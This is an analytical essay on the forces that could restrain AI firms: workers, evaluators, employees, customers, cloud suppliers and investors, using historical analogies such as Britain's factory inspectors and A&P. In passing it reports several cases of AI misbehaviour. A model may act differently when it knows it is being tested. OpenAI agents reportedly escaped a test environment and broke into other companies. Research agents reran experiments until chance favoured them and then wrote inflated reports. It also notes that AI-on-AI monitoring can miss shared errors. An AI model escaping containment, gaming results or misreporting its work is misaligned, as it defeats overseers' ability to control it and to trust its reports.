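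Customer support also provides the best measurement of expertise moving from some workers to others. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and beginners gained the most. The best workers' know-how had become useful without them, though the study does not show that they lost pay as a result. There is some evidence of that kind of loss among freelancers. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a working paper in which clients chose more on price and less on experience where AI could do much of the work.

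If an employer captures its workers' expertise, power moves from the workers to the employer, which may also gain more bargaining power with AI firms because it has expertise they lack. If an AI firm captures the expertise instead, both the workers and the employer lose power. For example, once a law firm's skill at drafting contracts is available in a general model, the law firm has less to offer its clients and may have to pay the AI firm to keep up with its rivals.

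*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of a company with senior and junior staff. In the model, AI vendors gradually learn the skills common across an industry, whatever any one company does, but knowledge of a company's own clients, old computer systems and past decisions reaches an AI system only through the company's senior staff. In the simulations, the number of senior staff halves by 2037 if the company captures their judgment and by 2051 if it captures none. These dates depend on assumed rates of capture, which Catrinescu calls the least certain part of the model.

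AI firms' standard contracts with businesses have generally ruled out training on a customer's data without permission, so most of the expertise these firms have absorbed probably came from public text and from experts they paid. Employers still depend on these firms, because a company that wants to switch vendors may be unable to retrieve the expertise its old vendor's system has captured. Meta is both an AI developer and an employer, and in 2026 it began recording its employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI systems to do computer tasks.

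### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Experts also depend on knowledge that nobody owns, such as textbooks, public forums and a profession's accumulated habits. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could erode this knowledge.

In one model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of a person's own situation. People who make the effort to learn gain both. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault fixes their own software and may also post the solution for others. An AI system that fixes the fault saves the programmer the effort, but then nobody posts the solution. As shared knowledge shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, so people make even less effort. If they cut back sharply enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The personal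 advice then becomes useless, because people need general knowledge to apply it.

More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person was right to use it. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that the model implies a policy of temporarily banning such AI while shared knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting its accuracy. It would be hard to persuade patients to accept deliberately worse medical advice. A less drastic remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which in the model always makes them better off.

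*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that knowledge collapses only if people greatly reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professions with compulsory training are therefore safer. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people would change its conclusions about stability. AI also produces some new knowledge, such as predictions of protein structures. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, general knowledge can still shrink but no longer disappears.

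The clearest measured decline is on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Catrinescu reports that it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The fall began before modern language models and sped up after ChatGPT appeared. The decline shows that programmers have largely stopped contributing to the forum, but not that they know less, since AI may now answer the same questions correctly.

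Evidence from medicine bears more directly on skill. A study of four Polish clinics, which Catrinescu also cites, looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of those performed before the clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4 percent of those performed afterward. The study compared two short periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

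New experts are also becoming harder to train. The Stanford payroll study found a shortfall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs, and by June 2026 it had widened to 19 percent. In Ide's model, the best practices could spread more slowly even without such a shortfall, if automation leads the best experts to take on fewer beginners and more beginners learn from weaker experts instead.

These problems could get worse if a few AI firms supply everyone's advice. In another model, from Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, replacing several specialized AI systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Outsiders would then have fewer independent sources to check an AI firm's claims against.

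### Who can judge frontier AI without the firms' help

The factory inspectors Britain appointed in the 1830s could judge a new industry independently because they had the right to enter mills and, later, evidence that the owners did not control. Laws of 1802 and 1819 had limited children's work in cotton mills, but they left enforcement to local magistrates and had little effect. The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors for the whole country and let them enter mills and question workers. The inspectors needed to know how old the children were, but they did not need to understand spinning as well as the owners did. At first they relied on doctors' certificates, and an owner could look for a doctor who would certify the age he wanted. Civil registration of births began in England and Wales in 1837, and an act of 1844 let the inspectors appoint the certifying doctors themselves.

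People who evaluate frontier AI need more technical skill than the factory inspectors did, and AI firms employ much of the available talent. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20 percent into academia. In 2011 the shares were nearly equal. Public bodies therefore recruit from the firms. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Recruits like him know where to look for problems, but an evaluator who hopes to return to a firm has a reason to treat it leniently.

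Universities are also short of computing power. In 2024 Stanford's language-processing group had 68 specialized AI chips, and Meta planned to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The British institute says its funding is £66 million a year, while Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

This gap matters more for finding out why a model behaves as it does than for testing a finished model, which costs far less than training one. To explain a model's behavior, researchers may need to train several large models in different ways and compare them. Academics can do this with small models, but they cannot be sure that the results hold for frontier models. The AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024.

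Access is the most serious limit, because money alone does not solve it. Anyone can test a released model through an ordinary account, and independent researchers regularly find faults this way. But a firm's terms may forbid some of the necessary experiments. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. Testing a model before release, or without its safeguards, requires the firm's cooperation.

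Evaluators have obtained a good deal of such cooperation. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release. But the terms can be restrictive. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it nonpublic information. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that its other published reports had not been subject to it.

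If an outside evaluator and a firm can't agree on access, the evaluator can still test the public version after release, and the firm can release the model without an outsider's endorsement. The firm loses little by doing so unless customers or governments insist on one. Access by agreement is therefore a weak check, since a firm that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next.

Evaluators also have nothing to check that is as easy to verify as a child's age. A model may behave differently during a test, which makes a passing result weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be undergoing a test.

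With so few experts available, evaluators will be tempted to use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with similar designs and training are likely to miss the same errors. If a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and the checker misses one in ten of those errors, 1 percent of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model and misses six in ten, the figure rises to 6 percent, though the checker's reports may look just as reassuring. Catalini and colleagues assume this overlap rather than measure it. Evaluators could reduce the risk by using a different developer's model as the checker and having people recheck a random sample of the answers.

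The factory inspectors' experience suggests that outsiders can judge an industry even when its insiders know far more, if they have a legal right to enter and can gather their own evidence. An AI evaluator with a legal right of access could publish a harsh report on a firm and still test its next model.

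## Whether AI firms' employees can restrain them

Employees of AI firms work with models before the public sees them, while outside evaluators must negotiate for that access. Employees can also withhold their labor. Since 2018 they have used this position several times to make demands, with very different results.

### Why AI firms fear losing staff

Most companies need only weeks to replace an employee who quits on principle. AI firms find it harder, according to *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 commentary for Brookings. An accomplished technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but new researchers take years to train, and the best were earning $5 million or more a year.

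Employees who leave can go straight to a rival. California, where most of these firms have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872. Employers have tried to limit this freedom in other ways. Apple, Google, Intel and several other companies agreed not to poach one another's staff, a practice the Justice Department stopped in 2010.

In the bargaining formula, a rival's job offer raises the employee's fallback, and the shortage of replacements lowers the firm's. Both help a researcher who wants higher pay more than one who wants the firm to change what it builds. Someone who objects to military work gains little by moving to a rival that also does it. Resignations can also weaken the next protest. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when leaving is easy, an organization first loses the people most likely to complain. Brookings adds that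 executives control training budgets and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign.

### Google staff and military work

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the staff, eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

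Project Maven is the best evidence that staff can restrain an AI firm. Google gave up work it had wanted after employees protested, even though they had neither a union nor a special law behind them. But the concession cost Google little, because the contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more. Other contractors carried on the project, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. By then it had also become less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. American law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it is unclear how far this covers protests about how customers use a product.

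A protest at one firm achieves little if a rival takes the contract. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees tried to prevent this with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist the pressure the Pentagon had put on Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both firms were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

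### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's staff used their leverage most forcefully in November 2023, when they helped their chief executive. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

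The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Signing also carried almost no risk once most colleagues had signed. Many employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

The board was supposed to be able to overrule management for the sake of OpenAI's mission. Employees may have had good reason to distrust its judgment, since it explained so little. Even so, they removed a check on the firm's management, using the greatest leverage any AI workforce has shown. A threat to quit over safety would be harder to organize, because it might lower the value of the employees' shares and no rival would have the same reason to hire all of them.

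### The right to warn

Employees can also restrain a firm by telling outsiders what they know, which takes far fewer people than a walkout. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he believed it would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after a journalist published the documents.

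The next month thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, the signatories said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised concerns. They asked firms to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal.

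California filled part of that gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the firm. An employee who talks to a newspaper may still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

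In the United States, federal protection for AI whistleblowers comes from laws written for other purposes. Employees can report suspected securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whatever their contracts say, and a 2016 law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected crime. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report public dangers even when no law has been broken. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI law since August 2026.

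Whistleblowing became somewhat safer in one respect for Anthropic's employees when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Employees of listed companies can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting that it misled shareholders. This protection might cover someone who reports a false statement to investors about safety, but not someone who reports a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

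### A letter that chief executives could sign

In July 2026 employees of rival firms joined a much larger appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

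The letter soon had 1,171 signatures, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the day after the letter appeared. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nobody threatened to stop work, and the letter did not ask any firm to slow down. OpenAI responded that it hoped to help develop such tools (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

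The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of a security failure a week earlier. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook Altman and led OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown in September, but if they already agreed with their employees, they were not giving in to them.

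Anthropic kept accelerating in the meantime. It gave METR, the nonprofit that had assessed GPT-5, about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its share sale showed it was willing to admit outside evaluators but not to slow down unless the whole industry did.

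The letter did show each signatory that hundreds of people at rival firms share the concern, which is useful for a later campaign. Employees who fear that their own restraint would only help a competitor need to know this before they can act together. They would still need an organization that could call a stoppage at several firms at once.

### Shares, votes and belief in the mission

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, 2026. Its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price, these were worth nearly $250 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives an average of over $40 million per employee, but early hires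 pull that average far upward. Some 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, so the typical holding was probably a little above $10 million.

If a safety measure lowers the share price by 5 percent, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $500,000. Few workers have ever had so much to lose from restraining their employer. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but donors also want their shares to be worth more.

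But the same wealth makes it easier to quit. Employees who leave normally keep the shares they have already earned and give up only those they have not. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell a limited portion on the first day of trading. Someone who has sold enough to live on can afford to resign in protest and depends less on the share price. On the day of the listing, The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave, though they may do so to start companies or retire rather than to protest.

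Employees' shares also carry votes. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with power over who sits on its board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If so, employees could help protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023 and backed management.

Many people join these firms because they believe that advanced AI is coming anyway and that their employer will handle it more responsibly than others would. This belief gives them a reason to warn colleagues about a danger, but also a reason not to slow the firm down. Employees of every leading firm can think the same way about their rivals. Brookings' investor suggests giving staff a formal say through an elected director or a works council, which management must consult. Either would let employees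 object without resigning or damaging the firm.

### How much AI research still needs people

All this leverage depends on the firm needing its researchers, and AI firms are trying to automate research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the company's figure for June 2026. By its October filing, the share was 90 percent, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build, and writing code is only part of research.

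Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and nothing else they do can go faster. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days takes 55. Even instant coding would only cut it to 50, doubling the pace of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. Until AI can also do the non-coding work, the people who do that work become more valuable, like the licensed staff in the insurance example.

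Anthropic's measure of who leads its research bears more directly on employees' leverage. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 percent early in the year, and collaborated on more than 90 percent, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The ratings use a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured at level 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the scale quite subjective, and Anthropic had its own models do the rating.

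A separate test measured whether AI could invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the later stage of a model's training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither system had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

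Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and it seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote reports that made their methods look more successful and original than they were. A firm relying on them would have needed skilled people to catch these misleading reports. Newer models did better, but they probably drew on the human method from their training data, and they still fell short of it.

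This was one research problem, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at others. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result on two more problems, where agents did all the engineering but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected their work. These tests are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because AI now does much of the work that researchers assign but is much less reliable at choosing a promising idea and judging honestly whether it worked. That gap may close quickly. In Anthropic's own test of difficult research decisions, Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

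Staff could lose most of their leverage well before AI replaces all of them. For example, if a firm has 1,000 researchers and needs any 600 of them to keep going, a walkout by half would stop its research. If AI lets 100 people supervise the same work, the firm can carry on after 900 have left, as long as the remaining 100 have the right skills. Managers and the employees with the most shares might be enough. The firm could also keep selling its existing models during a walkout, so even now a stoppage would hurt it mainly by letting rivals get ahead.

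Whistleblowing needs only one well-informed person, so it should survive longer than the threat of a walkout. But automation reduces the number of people who see what a firm is doing. At any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform, several times its number of employees. An agent might in principle report wrongdoing, and in tests in 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to apparent fraud. However, the firm can train its agents not to report wrongdoing.

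## Large buyers, suppliers and investors

An AI firm that automated all its research would still need other companies as customers, suppliers of computing power and investors. Galbraith expected large companies like these to restrain one another. His main example, after the steelworkers' union, was the grocery chain A&P, the world's largest retailer from 1920 into the 1960s.

### How A&P won its discounts

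In the 1920s a working-class American family spent about a third of its budget on food. Peaches might pass through a dozen hands between a Georgia orchard and a Wisconsin shop, and many of the brokers along the way took a commission. A&P avoided most of these middlemen, made some products in its own factories and demanded discounts from its suppliers. According to *Monopoly in Chains* (Levinson 2011), A&P charged 10 to 15 percent less than the typical independent grocer.

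The Seventh Circuit described A&P's buying methods in *United States v. New York Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co* (1949), an appeal the company lost. A&P threatened to put suppliers that refused its price on a private blacklist or to make the products itself. The second threat was credible because A&P already owned 70 factories in 1929. The company also made suppliers pay a broker's fee of up to 5 percent, although the "brokers" were its own employees. After Congress banned such fees, A&P had suppliers take the same amount off the invoice. From 1939 to 1941, special discounts and similar preferences made up 22 to 25 percent of its profits.

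A&P did much better against fruit and vegetable growers, who had little power, than against the three big soap makers. Galbraith's theory suggests that it should have gained most from its strongest suppliers, because they had monopoly profits to share. But Procter & Gamble, Lever Brothers and Colgate refused to give A&P larger advertising allowances than other shops received, and A&P could not make them. With growers, its produce subsidiary sometimes had them ship their crop without an agreed price, then offered one on arrival, when the produce was at risk of spoiling.

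*Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement* (Kirkwood, 2012) separates these two kinds of buyer power. A buyer facing many small sellers can underpay them, as a monopsonist underpays workers. A buyer with countervailing power restrains sellers who could otherwise overcharge, usually by playing one off against another. The buyer doesn't have to be dominant, and Kirkwood cites estimates that 10 to 20 percent of a supplier's sales can be enough if the buyer can steer its own customers from one brand to another. For comparison, A&P sold 12 to 14 percent of the country's groceries.

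### Why size is not enough

The soap makers' success against A&P fits later evidence that a large buyer needs another supplier it can turn to in order to win a discount. In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, Ellison and Snyder (2010) compared the prices that chain and independent drugstores paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. The chains got no discount on drugs still under patent. A pharmacist has to fill the prescription a customer brings in, so even a chain with thousands of stores could not threaten to buy a different drug. Once a patent had expired and other manufacturers could sell the same drug, the chains paid less than the independents, but by at most 2 percent.

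Hospitals paid much less than drugstores for drugs. A hospital can tell its doctors which of two similar drugs to prescribe, so it can threaten to stop buying from a manufacturer even while that manufacturer's drug is under patent. Britain's Competition Commission similarly found in 2008 that large supermarkets got discounts on store-brand goods, which many factories could make, but not on the manufacturers' own brands.

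The evidence on what insurers pay hospitals is less clear. In a study of Connecticut, the economist Alan Sorensen found that large insurers got only small discounts, while insurers that could send patients to cheaper hospitals got larger ones. Size did not help an insurer significantly more when it could also redirect patients. Ellison and Snyder did find that size helped drug buyers more when they could also switch suppliers, but the effect was small. In both industries, the ability to buy elsewhere mattered more than size.

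Snyder (2008) notes in *Countervailing Power*, a survey of the research, that a large buyer can also more credibly threaten to make the product itself, and that large orders may cost less per unit to produce and deliver. A discount that only reflects those lower costs does not reduce the supplier's monopoly profit.

### How the law treated A&P and the farmers

A&P had become powerful without any special law, but its opponents used the law against it. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the federal codes that had kept grocers from discounting. Levinson (2023) recounts in *The FTC may crack down on price discrimination. Will it matter?* that the wholesale grocers' lawyer drafted a bill within days to limit the ruling's effect. Congress passed it in 1936 as the Robinson-Patman Act, which allowed a manufacturer to give a volume discount only if the large order cost less to fill.

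Members of Congress and President Roosevelt knew that the law would raise grocery prices. Olson's theory explains why it passed anyway. The country had fewer than 14,000 grocery wholesalers, each with a business to lose, and tens of millions of shoppers who would each pay a little more. Between the bill's introduction and December 1937, the average listed grocery chain lost 58 percent of its stock market value, while the Dow Jones index rose 8 percent.

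In 1946 a federal judge convicted A&P and its owners of restraining trade, partly by charging low prices that smaller shops could not match. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 1949, reasoning that suppliers had made up for A&P's discounts by charging other shops more. Levinson, who is sympathetic to A&P, reasonably asks why suppliers able to charge other shops more would have waited for A&P to demand a discount. No economist testified at the trial. Economists have since built models in which a discount for one buyer raises prices for others, but only under certain conditions. After the appeal, the government sued to split A&P's stores into seven chains, but gave up in 1953. By the 1960s manufacturers were getting around the 1936 act by making special versions of their products for large chains.

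Antitrust law would ordinarily treat farmers who agree on a price as a cartel, and prosecutors had charged the leaders of several dairy cooperatives with price fixing. In 1922 the Capper-Volstead Act gave farmers the right to process and sell their products jointly, while letting the secretary of agriculture step in if a cooperative raised prices unduly. For dairy farmers at risk of prosecution, the cooperative was therefore closer to a state-enabled check. Some cooperatives had succeeded without the exemption. California's orange growers, whose cooperative later took the name Sunkist, had organized in the 1890s and sold most of the state's citrus by the 1910s.

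In *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Alexander (2020) explains the farm exemption as a political choice to put farmers' living standards ahead of competition. Congress had made the opposite choice about A&P, whose discounts also helped the public. Whether the law tolerates a strong buyer or seller therefore depends partly on who else its power hurts and how well they are organized.

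### When shoppers get the discount

The economist George Stigler raised a more basic objection in 1954. He saw no reason why two powerful companies would bargain for the public's benefit when they could keep the monopoly price and share the profit. Galbraith's theory explains why a strong buyer would want part of the seller's profit, but not why the buyer would pass any of it on to its customers.

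Suppose a chain can sell 100 boxes of cereal at $10 each or 110 boxes at $9.50. It pays the manufacturer $6 a box, so it earns $400 at the higher price and $385 at the lower one, and it charges $10. The chain then uses its size to win a flat $100 rebate from the manufacturer. The rebate adds $100 to its profit at either price, so it still charges $10 and its customers gain nothing.

A discount on each box can have a different result, because it makes extra sales more profitable. If the chain wins $2 off each box, it earns $600 by keeping its price at $10 and $605 by charging $9.50, so it lowers its price by 50 cents. The share of the discount that reaches shoppers, called pass-through, is 25 percent. If a nearby shop got the same discount and charged $9, the chain would have to pass on more.

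In *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, Dobson and Waterson (1997) modelled stores that bargain with a monopoly supplier. When stores merge, they may gain power over the supplier, but they also face less competition for shoppers. Dobson and Waterson found that mergers lower consumer prices only if shoppers regard the stores as very close substitutes. Even then, the supplier may protect its profit by refusing to supply some of the stores.

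*Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition* (Gaudin, 2017) extended the analysis to many more kinds of market. When fewer stores remain, each tends to raise its markup, which reduces sales. The manufacturer may cut its wholesale price to keep sales up, so stores often pay less after a market becomes more concentrated. But the larger markup generally outweighs the saving, and shoppers pay more.

*Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen, 2003) reached a more favorable result by modeling a dominant store that gains bargaining power while its small rivals stay in business. The supplier earns less from the dominant store, so it has a reason to charge the small ones less and sell more through them. Shoppers can gain, but only if the small stores are there. *The countervailing power hypothesis in the dominant firm-competitive fringe model* (Christou and Papadopoulos, 2015)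 replied that prices may not change if the supplier charges every store a fixed fee plus a price per unit. A stronger store can then bargain for a lower fixed fee, which has the same effect as the cereal rebate.

Evidence from American health insurance partly supports Stigler's doubts. Alexander cites studies in which larger insurers paid hospitals less while patients' premiums rose. Kirkwood is more hopeful about buyers that face strong competition for their own customers. A&P was one such buyer, in a country with more than 500,000 food stores. It chose to earn about one and a half cents on each dollar of sales and make its money on volume. Its shoppers benefited from its power over manufacturers because they could easily shop elsewhere.

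### Corporate customers and app stores

A company that buys AI is in the hospital's position if it can send the same work to another model. Apple was in that position when it needed a model for a new version of Siri. In 2025 it reportedly negotiated with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rejected Anthropic's price of several billion dollars a year, and settled on Google's Gemini for about $1 billion a year. Apple and Google announced their agreement in January 2026. Apple could offer an AI firm access to more than a billion devices, which few other customers can match.

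Most corporate customers can withhold only their own spending, and an AI firm with more demand than computing capacity can replace them easily. In August 2025 Anthropic limited weekly use of its coding tool, Claude Code, because a small number of subscribers were using so much of it.

Companies that build their own products on an AI firm's models can be much larger customers. Press estimates in mid-2025 attributed about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. By Kirkwood's standard, that should have given both companies considerable leverage, but their users wanted Claude, and Anthropic was selling Claude Code to the same programmers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Cursor has since done what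 A&P used to threaten, releasing its own coding model in October 2025.

Business customers have still won better terms. In March 2023, after developers complained, OpenAI stopped training by default on data that customers sent through its API. In late 2023 and early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to cover the legal costs of many business customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. No special law required either concession, which supports Galbraith's argument. But the firms made their copyright promises within months of one another, so competition for customers probably explains much of the change.

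These terms also protect only the customer. A bank that negotiates a lower price has no particular reason to ask for a safer model for everyone else, and it may keep the savings. Government agencies are also customers, but they at least answer to voters.

Apple and Google have a different kind of leverage because they can remove an AI firm's app from their app stores or charge a commission of up to 30 percent on subscriptions sold there. An AI firm cannot replace either store on a phone, but it can sell subscriptions on its own website, and most business customers never use an app store. Google also makes a rival model, while Apple has partnered with both OpenAI and Google. In January 2026 three US senators asked both companies to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualized images of women and children. Grok stayed in the stores, and xAI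 restricted the feature while governments in several countries were threatening to act.

### Cloud and chip companies

Cloud companies have more leverage over AI firms than most customers do, because an AI firm cannot train or run its models without data centers. It cannot easily replace a major provider in the short term, since large data centers take years to build, but over a longer period it can divide its work among several. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By November, OpenAI had also agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon.

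Microsoft used its leverage over OpenAI before losing it. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a more conventional company, and the two negotiated for much of 2025. In October, Microsoft accepted a stake of about 27 percent and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The agreement also required an independent panel to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide this alone. Microsoft thus won an outside check on OpenAI, but it did so because some of its own commercial rights depended on whether OpenAI had built such AI.

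Many of these suppliers are also owners. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google held about 14 percent of the company in early 2025. That November Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $15 billion more between them, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, reported in January 2025 that the earlier partnerships required the AI firms to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

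A supplier that owns part of an AI firm still has reason to bargain hard over the fees it charges the firm, but it also gains when the firm charges the public more. Suppose a cloud company owns 14 percent of an AI firm. If it raises its fees to the firm by $100 million, it loses only $14 million of that through its stake. If the AI firm earns another $100 million by charging the public more, the cloud company gains $14 million. Stigler worried that two strong companies would find it profitable to share a monopoly gain, and a stake settles in advance how they divide it. Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, generally at about the price Anthropic charges, so those customers have mostly not benefited from any better terms the two companies have won.

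AI firms have tried to reduce their dependence on any one chip designer. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips for all three designers, is much harder to avoid. It could stop an AI firm's expansion by refusing to make the firm's chips, but it would lose sales and gain nothing obvious. TSMC's position is more useful to a government that wants to control where the chips go.

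### Investors before and after a listing

Investors have had strong leverage over AI firms that needed money to keep growing, but they have sometimes used it to remove limits on a firm. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later capped the profits its investors could earn. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors won the right to turn their investment into debt if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, removing the cap on profits, though its nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board.

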